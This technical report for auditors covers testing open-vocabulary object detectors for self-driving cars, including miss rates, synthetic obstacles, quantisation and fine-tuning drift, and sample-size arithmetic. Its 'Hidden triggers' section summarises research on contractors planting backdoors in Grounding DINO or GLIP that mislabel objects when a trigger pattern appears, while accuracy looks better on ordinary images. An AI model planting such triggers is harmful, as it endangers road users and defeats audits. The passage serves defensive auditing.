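| Miss rate whatever the name | share of real objects that get no box at all |
| Confusion matrix | the most confident name for each object found, against its true class |
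| False alarms | boxes that cover no real object, per hour of driving |
| False reports of absent classes | for each class, share of images without it in which the detector reports it |
| Effect of wording | lowest and highest miss rate for each hazard over several plausible names |
| Label errors | share of apparent false alarms that turn out to be real objects, and share of objects that only a second search finds |

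The first two numbers separate finding an object from labeling it correctly. Suppose the test images contain 200 mattresses, and the detector draws a box on 150 of them, labeling 120 "mattress" and 30 "traffic barrier". It misses 25% of the mattresses and fails to label 40% correctly, including the ones it missed. The 25% is the relevant figure if replays show that the car's planning software brakes safely for a barrier, but the 40% is relevant if the software needs the correct label.

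The developer should list the miss rate for each class, starting with the worst, and report base and novel classes separately. Averaging the rates would hide a class the model misses, such as ladders, among nine it detects well. A combined score is also unnecessary, because the acceptable miss rate for a plastic bag differs from that for a child.

Each percentage should be reported with the number of objects it is based on. Three misses among 20 ladders and 150 among 1,000 both give a miss rate of 15%, but the first result could easily be due to chance.

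## Do benchmark scores carry over to streets and other places of use?

An auditor who asks for a miss rate must also choose which images to measure it on. COCO and LVIS consist of everyday photographs, usually taken by someone who aimed the camera at something interesting. A windscreen camera mostly records empty road, and the object that matters may be a small grey shape near the kerb. A detector that finds mattresses in bedroom photographs could miss a mattress lying by the road.

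Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested four open-vocabulary detectors on street scenes with real obstacles and thousands of artificial ones.

### Real obstacles on real roads

The real obstacles come from LostAndFound, a dataset of street scenes in which small objects such as toys lie on the road at various distances. Mütze and colleagues kept the 179 test images with exactly one labelled object that covers at least 3,000 pixels. Because nobody can name an unexpected object in advance, they tried five general prompts. A box counted as correct if its confidence reached 0.1 and its IoU with the object exceeded 0.5. For comparison, they ran Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector trained on the 80 COCO classes.

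The table gives the results for two of the four detectors. The area under the precision-recall curve runs from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Prompt | Area under the curve | Objects missed (of 179) | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 0.65 | 25 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO | "object", "animal" and "person" | 0.17 | 12 | 2,540 |
| Grounding DINO | "object on the street" | 0.36 | 17 | 2,033 |
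| Grounding DINO | "obstacle on the street" | 0.07 | 61 | 1,562 |
| YOLO-World | "object" | 0.12 | 157 | 0 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 0.59 | 46 | 197 |
| YOLO-World | "obstacle on the street" | 0.04 | 170 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN | none | 0.02 | 142 | 680 |

These results support the case for broad training. Without training on this dataset and given only the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 obstacles, while the conventional detector missed 142. Its area under the curve was 0.65, compared with 0.02 for the conventional detector.

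These scores are still far from what a car needs. Missing 25 of 179 objects is a miss rate of 14%, and the test left out the smallest objects. An obstacle that covers 3,000 pixels at 30 metres covers only about 750 at 60 metres, so the test gives little evidence of how well models detect obstacles that are still far away.

Grounding DINO also drew more than ten false boxes per image. That figure probably overstates the false alarms, because LostAndFound does not label every object in its pictures, such as parked cars. Even so, the driving software would have to determine which of a dozen boxes to brake for. Every one of these images also contains an obstacle, unlike most stretches of road, so false alarms on an empty road need a separate test. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them With Open-Vocabulary Detectors* reports that such detectors often make confident false detections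 in images that contain none of the named objects. It traces the problem to the layers where Grounding DINO and similar models mix text with image features.

The choice of prompt matters as much as the choice of detector. YOLO-World missed 46 objects with the prompt "object on the street" and 170 with "obstacle on the street", which an engineer might well use. With the second prompt, it returned only ten boxes in all 179 images, so the wording seems to have pushed nearly every confidence score below 0.1.

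The area under the curve is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. The prompt that gave Grounding DINO its highest area missed twice as many objects as the three-word list, whose area was only 0.17.

### An object's position matters more than its kind

To find out what makes an obstacle hard to detect, Mütze and colleagues put many different objects in the same place using inpainting, in which an image generator repaints part of a picture to match a text prompt. In each of the 179 scenes, they masked an oval where the real object lay and had the generator fill it 20 times. Each prompt combined up to four random nouns from WordNet, so the results were often odd hybrids. The researchers removed the failed attempts by hand, which left 3,539 images, and made three more sets with slightly different generator settings.

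In some scenes, Grounding DINO missed the object almost every time, whatever the generator had painted there, while in most scenes it missed none. Misses per scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 between any two of the four sets. Because the scenes stayed the same while the objects changed, differences between kinds of object cannot explain this pattern.

The correlation between painted and real objects was lower, ranging from 0.44 to 0.61. This may be partly because each scene has only one real object, which the detector either finds or misses, so the real results cannot closely follow a count out of 20.

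Each painted object took the size of the one it replaced, so the cause could still have been the scene, the object's position or its size. Mütze and colleagues therefore chose several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, placing a random object in a box of 100 by 130 pixels at a random position on the road in each copy. For every pixel, they calculated recall, the share of the objects covering it that the detector found. If the detector found 10 of the 40 objects covering a pixel, recall there was 0.25.

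Grounding DINO missed many objects in some patches of road within scenes that had seemed easy, and found them in some patches within scenes that had seemed hard. Mütze and colleagues repeated the test on NuImages, another driving dataset, painting in only robots to hold the kind of object constant, and the misses still formed clusters.

This is good evidence that position matters, but weaker evidence that the kind of object does not. Mütze and colleagues did not report miss rates for particular kinds, and hybrids of random nouns may resemble one another more than a ladder resembles a mattress. The fixed box size is another weakness, because an object 130 pixels high is plausible close to the car but would be several metres tall near the horizon. Some clusters may therefore come from unrealistically large objects. Position also correlates with shadow, road texture and background, any of which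 could be the real cause.

The result gives an auditor who is limited to 1,000 test images a reason to photograph 20 kinds of object in 50 positions each instead of 1,000 kinds in one position. The photographs of each object should vary in distance, lighting and road surface as well as in where the object appears in the picture. The auditor also has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the detector or the prompt, because the blind spots moved when either one changed. YOLO-World had trouble over most of the road, while Grounding DINO had distinct weak areas and did better elsewhere.

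An obstacle may move out of a detector's blind spot as the car approaches, because its position in the image changes. But on a straight road, an obstacle far ahead in the car's own lane stays near the middle of the image for some time. The auditor should therefore film whole approaches and record the distance at which the detector first detects the object.

### Can painted objects stand in for real ones?

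With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO had almost the same area under the curve on generated objects as on real ones (0.66 and 0.65). Mütze and colleagues take this as a sign that generated objects are about as hard for it to detect as real ones. The scores differ much more for other detectors and prompts. The next table shows the share of objects missed with the prompt "object on the street". MDETR and OmDet are the other two open-vocabulary detectors in the study.

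| Detector | Real objects missed (%) | Painted objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 9.5 | 26.4 |
| MDETR | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| YOLO-World | 25.7 | 49.4 |
| OmDet | 29.6 | 26.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (no prompt) | 79.3 | 38.3 |

A developer choosing between MDETR and OmDet based on painted objects would pick OmDet, but OmDet missed almost three times as many real objects as MDETR. Faster R-CNN also overtakes YOLO-World, but that result looks doubtful. Faster R-CNN's false boxes rose from 3.8 to 11.4 per image, although the scenes differed only in the painted patch and the other detectors' false boxes hardly changed. It may have run with different settings in the two tests.

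Some of the misses on painted objects are also scoring errors. The scorer used the outline of the original object, but the painted object may fill only part of it. When Mütze and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, Grounding DINO's area under the curve with the prompt "object" rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on painted objects but only from 0.65 to 0.68 on real ones. An auditor who uses painted images should have people draw new boxes around what the generator produced.

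Another worry is that the detector reacts to traces of the painting and not to the object. Mütze and colleagues checked this in small trials with Grounding DINO:

| What they put on the road | Images with a detection |
|---|---|
| plain white oval | 175 of 179 |
| plain grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| patch of road copied from elsewhere in the scene | 1 of 16 |
| repainted road with no object | 0 of 21 |

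The last two rows suggest that the seam around a painted patch does not trigger a detection by itself, though 37 images is a small sample. With the same prompt, Grounding DINO found exactly as many grey ovals as real obstacles, which shows that an object doesn't need to resemble anything in particular to be detected. This may help the model detect unfamiliar objects, but it could also make it mistake a puddle or a patch of fresh asphalt for an obstacle.

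Training results give better evidence that painted objects have something in common with real ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) painted unusual objects into street images and trained a detector to put them in one extra class for unknown objects. It found 64.6% of the real obstacles in LostAndFound. A detector trained on the same kind of street images without painted objects found 28.7%, even though its boxes counted whatever class it gave them. The detector trained with painted objects also drew fewer false boxes, 2,565 compared with 3,932.

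The benefit of training with painted objects depended on the setting. On RoadAnomaly, whose pictures come from the web rather than a car-mounted camera, recall was slightly lower with the painted objects than without them (57.3% and 60.9%), though false boxes fell from 6,772 to 1,222. An open-vocabulary detector without this training had an AP of 48.5 on one street test set and 22.7 on two others. A good result on one set of road obstacles is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

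Inpainting often fails to follow the text prompt. A generator prompted to replace a car with a penguin may paint another car or leave the road empty. Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO to check each picture. They restored the original where the detector recognised the old class and deleted the label where it found nothing. This is a sensible way to save work on training data, but it would be circular in a test of Grounding DINO, because the check would remove the objects that the detector misses. A test set needs to be checked by people or by a very different model.

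Painted objects are therefore useful for comparing positions and finding suspected weaknesses in one detector, but the miss rate and the ranking of detectors may not hold for real objects.

### Automatic search for failing subgroups

The heatmaps of missed objects are a simple case of a more general method of finding groups of images on which a detector does unusually badly. The auditor lists attributes that might matter, such as position, size, colour and weather. A generator makes images for each combination, the detector runs on all of them, and a program lists the combinations with the highest miss rates. This search can reveal, for example, that a detector with a good average misses dark objects in the left lane in rain.

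It is hard to make the generator produce what the auditor specifies. Boreiko (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, notes that a text prompt gives poor control over an object's location, size and orientation. Colour is unreliable too, since a generator prompted for a red car by a white wall may mix up the two colours. SCROD therefore combines several generative models to control these attributes in street scenes. It focuses on cars, but according to Boreiko it extends to other objects that are well represented in the generators' training data. This requirement excludes many of the hazards an auditor would most like to test, because a generator will render a type of barrier badly if it was rare in the training data.

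*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies controllable image generators to detectors for aerial images, so the approach is not limited to driving.

Some subgroups also fail by chance. Ten positions, five sizes, eight colours and four kinds of weather give 1,600 combinations. If the detector misses 10% of objects in every combination and the auditor makes 20 images of each, about 18 combinations will show a miss rate of 30% or more by luck. The auditor should generate new images for the worst combinations, keep those that fail again, and confirm them with real objects.

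This kind of search misses any failure that depends on an attribute that isn't on the list. Augustin and colleagues avoided this limit by searching real pictures from the web, but that method can find only situations that someone has photographed.

### New classes in unfamiliar kinds of picture

On the road, an unfamiliar object may appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as a mattress in fog. *ODOV*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for such combinations. Its dataset, OD-LVIS, has 46,949 images with the 1,203 LVIS classes in 15 "domains". Six are imaging conditions (rain, haze, lighting changes, low resolution, noise and blur), and nine are artistic styles such as watercolours and cartoons.

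They ran the same detectors on OD-LVIS and on ordinary LVIS. In the table, the ordinary AP comes first.

| Detector | Rare classes | Frequent classes |
|---|---|---|
| OV-DQUO (larger version) | 39.5 → 21.2 | 28.5 → 16.4 |
| CLIPSelf (larger version) | 34.9 → 20.2 | 35.6 → 22.5 |
| YOLOE | 29.1 → 6.8 | 36.5 → 13.7 |
| YOLO-World | 22.9 → 19.3 | 35.4 → 21.9 |

Most of these scores fall by about 40% or more. It is less clear whether a new setting lowers scores by a larger share for new classes. OV-DQUO and CLIPSelf lost a slightly larger share of their AP on rare classes than on frequent ones, and YOLOE lost a much larger share, but YOLO-World lost a far smaller one. YOLO-World and YOLOE were also trained on other datasets without holding out the rare LVIS classes, so they may have seen boxes for those classes in training.

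The order of the detectors changed too. YOLOE was six points ahead of YOLO-World on rare classes in ordinary LVIS, but 12.5 points behind on OD-LVIS. YOLOE's fall is steep enough that it should be checked with an independent run, but an engineer who chose between the two by LVIS score might have picked the one that copes worse with change.

Nine of the 15 domains are art, so the averages do not estimate performance on a road. A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to driving. They added haze and noise to images and tested a detector of the same family as CLIPSelf. The detector's AP was 26.5 on the original images, 24.5 with light haze and 20.7 with heavier haze. Noise lowered it much further, to 13.7 and 12.3. An auditor should therefore test with the car's own camera at night, when its pictures are noisiest.

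Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) got similar results in an earlier study, *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*. They tested OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO on versions of COCO with corrupted images, geometric distortions and other changes, and concluded that robustness remains a challenge for all three.

LVIS scores do not predict the LostAndFound results well either. In the comparison described earlier, the small Grounding DINO scored 10.1 on rare classes, less than half of YOLO-World's 22.9. On LostAndFound, it missed fewer obstacles than YOLO-World with all five prompts, but it also drew many more false boxes, and YOLO-World had the larger area under the curve with the prompt "object on the street". Which model is better on the road depends on how many false alarms the car can tolerate, which rare-class AP does not measure.

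### Surgical tools and hand X-rays

The gap between benchmark and real-world performance can be far wider outside driving. In *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zohar, Lozano and colleagues (2023) first tested OWL-ViT on a COCO-based benchmark where the detector must also find objects whose class names it isn't given. Using names guessed by a language model, OWL-ViT found 79.0% of these objects, while the best detector without web-scale training found 31.6%.

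They then tested OWL-ViT on five specialist datasets, giving it the correct names of the more common half of the classes. The last column shows the score of their method, FOMO, which adapts OWL-ViT with up to 100 labelled examples of each class.

| Images | mAP with class names only | mAP with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aquarium animals | 35.9 | 50.1 |
| Aerial photographs | 8.2 | 25.3 |
| Surgical tools under a microscope | 2.9 | 29.0 |
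| Video game | 0.9 | 10.7 |
| Bones in hand X-rays | 0.2 | 21.8 |

OWL-ViT found far more objects from held-out classes than earlier detectors on the COCO-based benchmark, but failed almost completely on hand X-rays, where both the images and the words were unfamiliar. The model's text vocabulary contains all the aquarium class names but only 8% of the surgical tool names, which fits the evidence that accuracy increases with exposure. Five datasets are too few to tell how much of the failure is due to unfamiliar words.

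Labelled examples helped more than any choice of names. Even simply averaging the examples' embeddings reached 26.0 on surgical tools and 23.2 on X-rays. A hospital that wants to track instruments during surgery should therefore label some of its own images before it relies on names, then measure how many instruments the detector still misses.

OWL-ViT dates from 2022, so these figures no longer show how well the best detectors perform. But the problem persists, and researchers were still working on ways to adapt open-vocabulary detectors to X-ray images in 2025 (Garcia-Fernandez, Vaquero and colleagues, *Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision*). An airport that wants to screen baggage should ask for results on its own scanners, because a high score on photographs doesn't show that a detector will work on X-ray images.

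### Unfamiliar animals on the road

A recent driving study separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar objects. In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each pixel of a street scene by how suitable the area is for driving and how serious a collision with it would be, instead of by class name. The second property, vulnerability, is highest for pedestrians, cyclists and animals. VOLA takes its image features from a vision-language model, while the comparison models learned from images alone. All of them were trained on the same 3,752 frames from a driving simulator.

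The first column of figures shows how well each model's vulnerability map overlapped with the correct one on real streets with familiar objects. The other two show how much of the area covered by unfamiliar living things, such as horses and cows, each model rated as most vulnerable.

| Model | Familiar street scenes (overlap, %) | Unfamiliar, real photographs (%) | Unfamiliar, simulated scenes (%) |
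|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 81.5 | 20.4 | 25.4 |
| UperNet | 80.7 | 45.0 | 39.2 |
| VOLA | 80.4 | 77.5 | 54.9 |
| SegFormer | 77.5 | 69.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 74.2 | 60.0 | 48.1 |

The model with the best score on familiar scenes was the worst on unfamiliar animals in real photographs. VOLA did best on these photographs, which supports the view that broad training on images and text helps with unlabelled objects. SegFormer was second best on real animals but by far the worst on simulated ones, another reason to be cautious about artificial test scenes.

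All five models did well at the simpler task of detecting obstacles. In the real photographs, each marked at least 97.8% of the area of the unfamiliar objects as unsuitable for driving. This ability carried over to new objects much better than the ability to recognize that something is alive, which gives some support to the argument that a car often doesn't need to name an object correctly.

That success required training on the property itself. Zhang and colleagues also gave six existing models written descriptions of the categories, with no further training. On the real photographs, these models marked between 1.4% and 69.4% of the obstacles' area as unsuitable for driving. They weren't designed for such abstract descriptions, so the comparison puts them at a disadvantage, but a map of safe areas made from a prompt alone would mark many obstacles as clear road. No car has yet driven using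 VOLA's maps, so its effect on collisions is unknown.

### Field data that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares benchmark scores with misses in ordinary driving. A developer could do so with footage from its own vehicles:

- It chooses several detectors with clearly different novel AP and fixes the threshold, class list and prompt for each.
- It runs all of them on the same recorded drives, without letting them control the car.
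- It sets the thresholds so that every detector raises the same number of false alarms per hour.
- For each real obstacle, it records which detectors reported it while the car could still stop.

Benchmark gains carry over if detectors with higher novel AP also miss fewer obstacles, including in other cities and seasons. If misses do not fall as novel AP rises, novel AP should not be used in the safety case. The detectors must be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because one that draws boxes around everything would otherwise miss the fewest obstacles.

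The hardest part is knowing which obstacles were there. If the developer looks only at objects that at least one detector reported, the count omits any that all of them missed. The developer therefore needs independent sources, such as lidar, people who watch the footage, reports from road crews, and moments when the human driver braked or swerved.

Comparing two such sources also gives an estimate of how many obstacles both missed. Suppose people watching the footage find 80 obstacles, road crews report 50, and 40 are on both lists. The viewers found 40 of the crews' 50, or 80%. If they found 80% of all obstacles, there were 100 in total, and since the two lists together contain 90, both missed 10. The true number is probably higher, because an object that is hard to see in the footage may also be hard for a road crew to notice.

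Obstacles are rare, so most recorded hours will contain none. Collections of hazard videos can fill part of the gap. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes about 700 annotated dashcam videos, including clips of kangaroos, wild boars and debris on the road. The annotations include the time left before the hazard or accident, and some clips also have labels for the driver's reaction. An auditor could use these clips to test whether a detector reports the hazard before a human driver responds. Entrants in the 2COOOL competition submit written incident reports, and the competition does not score detectors this way.

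Such videos are a selected sample, because people tend to keep and share footage in which something happened. A developer can use them to measure how often a detector misses a kangaroo that is in view. To measure how often a car encounters a kangaroo, or how often the detector would make the car brake for no reason on an ordinary drive, the developer needs continuous recordings from the roads where the car will drive.

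## Is the component in use the one that was tested?

Testing a detector on footage from a developer's own roads provides evidence about the version tested. Before the detector goes on sale, engineers may compress it to fit the car's computer, retrain it on new images, reword a class name or raise a threshold. The version in the car may then behave differently from the one they tested.

A test score applies only to the whole configuration that was tested: the weights (the numbers a network learns in training), the class list, the prompts, the thresholds, the image resolution, the numerical precision and the filter that removes overlapping boxes. Changing any of these can affect the detection of novel classes much more than that of base classes.

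### Changes that leave the weights alone

Detectors often assign lower confidence to novel classes, so raising the confidence threshold can remove detections of unfamiliar objects, such as mattresses, while keeping those of cars. Average precision (AP) would stay the same because it is calculated across thresholds, not at the one in use.

The overlap filter can have a similar effect. Many filters compare only boxes with the same label. If the version in the vehicle compares all boxes, it may delete a mattress with a confidence of 0.4 because its box heavily overlaps that of a car just behind it with a confidence of 0.9. The software may also shrink the picture. Going from 1,920 to 640 pixels across reduces a mattress 60 pixels wide to 20, and small objects tend to get lower confidence, especially in rare classes.

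Published methods can change a detector's output without retraining its network. *ProCal* (2026) adjusts the detector's scores while it runs. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) replaces the wording of each class in OWL-ViT with an embedding learned from labelled examples.

| Change | AP on novel or rare classes | AP on base or frequent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores, COCO | 37.4 → 40.1 | 54.8 → 54.3 |
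| Learned class names, LVIS | 17.7 → 28.5 | 34.4 → 35.6 |

Both changes are improvements, but a developer who tests with the adjusted scores and ships without them loses 2.7 points on novel classes, while the base classes gain half a point. (The rare classes in the second row had labelled examples, so 28.5 is not a score on novel classes.) Even a single learned offset added to the scores raised rare-class AP by 2.1 points in *Multi-Modal Classifiers for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023).

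Some differences between the tested component and the deployed one are hard to notice because nobody chose them. *SysNoise* (2023) kept the weights fixed and varied the software around them. Different programs decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, resize images by different rules and round bounding-box coordinates differently. Detection scores on COCO dropped by up to 10.67%. Developers often train with one set of tools and deploy with another, so the auditor should test on the car's own hardware and software.

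### Compression

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits than the usual 32, which saves memory and time. Eight bits allow 256 different values, but four allow only 16, so 4-bit values spread evenly between −1 and 1 are about 0.13 apart. Rounding errors partly cancel out, but a detector that separates "mattress" from "traffic barrier" by a small difference in similarity may lose that difference. Park, Kang and colleagues (*CR-QAT*, 2026) found that simple 4-bit quantisation severely damages the match between image regions and words in open-vocabulary detectors.

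The loss of accuracy depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. In *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025), converting YOLOv8, a conventional detector, to 8-bit integers lowered its mAP by about 6.5 points, while dynamic quantisation lowered it by at most 0.1. A developer also cannot rely on results from another model. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) applied one 8-bit format to several robot-control models. On one set of tasks, the success rate of π0.5 stayed at 99.0%, while that of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

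Average accuracy can also hide losses concentrated in particular images or classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed image classifiers kept nearly the same overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2021) reports heavy losses on trucks, trains and buses and smaller ones on cars, the dominant class in its data. Compression may harm novel classes even more, since confidence scores for them are often already low, but neither study tested this.

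The configuration includes even the program that performs the conversion. According to Ultralytics' *Google LiteRT Export*, which documents one such program, an 8-bit export of some detectors switches to a different output layer that needs a separate overlap filter. Ultralytics reports in one release note that it fixed an 8-bit export fault that had reduced accuracy, and in another that it made the overlap filter more accurate in compressed models. A developer who exports the same weights with a newer version of the program may therefore get a different detector.

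### Fine-tuning on a few classes

Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained detector by training it further on pictures from the place where it will work. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the rest of what the detector had learned. They fine-tuned OWLv2 on 247 images with 22 classes of tabletop objects, then tested it on 21,861 objects in COCO photographs whose classes were not among the 22. An object counts as covered if any of the detector's 300 top-ranked boxes fits it, whatever label the box has.

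| Test of OWLv2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on tabletop images | 63.79 | 79.77 |
| AP on COCO objects outside the 22 classes | 55.64 | 7.17 |
| Share of those objects covered, IoU 0.5 (%) | 97.96 | 78.00 |
| Share of those objects covered, IoU 0.7 (%) | 90.06 | 37.82 |
| Share of COCO objects from the 22 classes covered, IoU 0.7 (%) | 91.19 | 48.99 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would ship the new version. On the other objects, the detector lost 87% of its AP but only a fifth of its coverage at the looser threshold, so naming and ranking them suffered more than locating them.

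The last row also matters for listed hazards, because coverage of the 22 classes fell sharply too when the objects appeared in COCO photographs instead of on the familiar table. A car's detector fine-tuned on one city could therefore get worse at finding listed hazards in another, and a test in the first city would not reveal it.

The in-domain score is also a poor guide to how much coverage of other objects a detector loses. Bui and colleagues obtained two versions of YOLOX, a conventional detector, with the same mAP of 18.16 on pictures of car parts and damage. One version covered 61.13% of the other COCO objects, while the second covered 72.50%. The loss can also vary when the same training is repeated. Five runs of OWLv2 lost between 9.5% and 33.9% of their coverage. A retrained detector therefore needs its own test, even if the training procedure has not changed.

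Ranking explains more of the lost coverage than the training signal that teaches detectors to treat unlabelled objects as background. When Bui and colleagues blocked part of that signal in two detectors, they recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the lost coverage. On the tabletop data, YOLOX's loss shrank from 10.50 points to 0.82 when they counted all 8,400 of its boxes instead of the top 300. YOLOX still drew boxes around the objects but ranked them too low, which in a car would have the same effect as not detecting the objects.

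These results measure forgetting of the COCO classes, which the detectors had already learned, so they do not show that fine-tuning always harms novel classes. In the same study, three other detectors covered slightly more objects after fine-tuning from LVIS classes that their earlier training had not included. *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023), which introduced OWLv2, reports that fine-tuning on the LVIS base classes raised AP on the rare ones. Those 866 base classes are far more varied than 22 kinds of tabletop object, which may explain the difference. *Anticipating Future Object Compositions without Forgetting* (2024) reports that Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on a narrow dataset of simple shapes, reached an mAP of 91.0 on that dataset while its performance on COCO fell by 29.3%.

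Freezing part of the network is the usual precaution, but it was unreliable. In three of seven series of experiments by Bui and colleagues, training the whole network did less damage than training some part of it. Mixing the old weights back in worked better:

new weights = 0.25 × weights before fine-tuning + 0.75 × weights after

This raised coverage in all six detector and dataset combinations tested and lowered in-domain mAP by at most 2.47 points. The tests did not include OWLv2, which can still name other classes. *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving all the original weights unchanged. This preserves results with the old class list, but in detectors such as GLIP, adding a class name can still change the scores of the other classes.

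### Checking the configuration

The developer first fixes every setting and computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The files should include the original weights, the exported model, the class list, the prompts and the software around the network. The car can recompute the fingerprints when it starts and shut down if any differ. Even if the files match, another chip may process them slightly differently. The developer should also store the detector's boxes for a few hundred reference images and check that the production unit reproduces them within a stated tolerance.

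Next, someone independent of the developer reruns the reported test on the production unit. If the miss rates differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor looks for the setting that changed. Equal miss rates are not enough to show that the two versions behave the same, because they can miss different objects. Suppose both miss 100 of 1,000 obstacles, but the new version misses 50 that the old one found. If most of those 50 are children, the update has made the car more dangerous. *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?* (2025) reports that even a comparatively mild 8-bit method changed an average of 4.71% of the answers given by LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The auditor should ask for a list of newly missed objects as well as the totals.

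A rerun cannot show whether the developer tuned the detector to the test. A developer who tries ten prompts on known images and keeps the best will report a miss rate that is partly due to luck. The auditor therefore needs a second set of images, unseen by the developer, that shows the same hazards in new places. The developer submits the fingerprints before the test starts. Afterwards, the auditor returns only the totals, since detailed results would let the developer tune the next version to these images too. If the developer needs to see the failures, the auditor has to replace those images.

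Developers have to rerun the novel-class tests after every update, including updates to the export program or the camera software. Bui and colleagues suggest comparing coverage before and after fine-tuning as a condition for releasing a safety-critical system, which takes one extra test run on each version. They warn that a detector can pass this test and still fail on the road. A car's developer should also compare miss rates at the operating threshold.

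### Hidden triggers

All these tests assume that a detector behaves in the car as it does on the test images, but an attacker can break that assumption. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, showed that a contractor who adapts Grounding DINO or GLIP for a customer could leave a hidden trigger in it. When a particular pattern appears in the image, the detector mislabels an object or fails to report it.

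When the trigger was present, Grounding DINO misnamed most of the marked objects in all six datasets. On ordinary pictures, it was more accurate than before the adaptation, so the customer would have seen an improvement. A high score on ordinary pictures, including withheld ones, is therefore no evidence against a hidden trigger.

Raj and Arora also tried several defences on the finished detector. Disturbing the image or rewording a class name weakened the effect to varying degrees, and a method that masks suspicious patches slightly strengthened it. An auditor who tries such defences and finds nothing cannot conclude that the detector is clean.

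Fingerprints show whether the files changed after the tests, but not whether they already contained a trigger. The fingerprints must cover every part the contractor added, since the contractor can add parts without changing the original weights. Records of who trained each part, and on what data, narrow down where tampering could have happened. The developer can also redo the contractor's adaptation from the original weights. This removes a trigger that the contractor added, but not one in the original model or in poisoned training images.

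### What an auditor can check without the weights

Auditors seldom get model weights or training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) reports that recent audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on query access, which lets auditors submit inputs and see outputs. It argues that access to weights allows stronger attacks and closer study of how a model works, and that documents and data help auditors design better-targeted tests.

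*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. It adds that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. For a car, this holds only if the auditor queries the production version. A detector on the developer's server may have the same weights as the one in the car but a different resolution, numerical precision or overlap filter.

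| Question | Query access only | Weights, code, training data and records as well |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it miss the hazards tested? | measurable | measurable |
| Did an update make it worse? | measurable if the old version is still available | measurable, and easier to trace to a cause |
| Is the tested version the one in the car? | different outputs reveal a change, but equal outputs do not prove identity | fingerprints can be compared with those in the car |
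| Was a class absent from training? | only for objects newer than the data | searchable, if the records are complete |
| Does it contain a hidden trigger? | cannot be ruled out | more ways to search, but still no proof of absence |

With query access, an auditor can make the most important measurements for a claim about known hazards, provided the auditor also gets the detector's boxes below the confidence threshold. Without those boxes, the auditor cannot tell whether the detector missed a mattress or found it with too little confidence. Sending queries to the developer's server also reveals the withheld pictures to the developer.

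The developer can solve both problems by lending the auditor a production unit that works without a network connection and outputs every bounding box. The auditor can then test the unit without seeing its weights or sharing the pictures with the developer. For measuring missed objects, the unit is more useful than the weights of a laboratory version that no car will run. Checking a claim that nobody tampered with the training still requires the training records.

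## How much testing does a safety claim need?

An auditor with a production unit can put obstacles in front of it and count how many it misses. If it reports all of the first 50, that is encouraging, but a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 100 would also do this about 60% of the time. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes more trials, and a claim about objects that nobody listed needs a different kind of test.

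### What a clean test supports

Let p be the true miss rate and n the number of independent trials. The probability that the detector misses nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred clean trials therefore support a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A few misses make the test considerably longer:

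| Misses | 95% upper limit | Trials to support 1% | Trials to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

The developer has to fix the length of the test in advance and report every attempt. A detector that misses exactly 1% of obstacles has a 4.9% chance of detecting all 300 obstacles in a test. A developer who keeps repeating the test with new obstacles has about an even chance of getting a result with no misses within 14 attempts.

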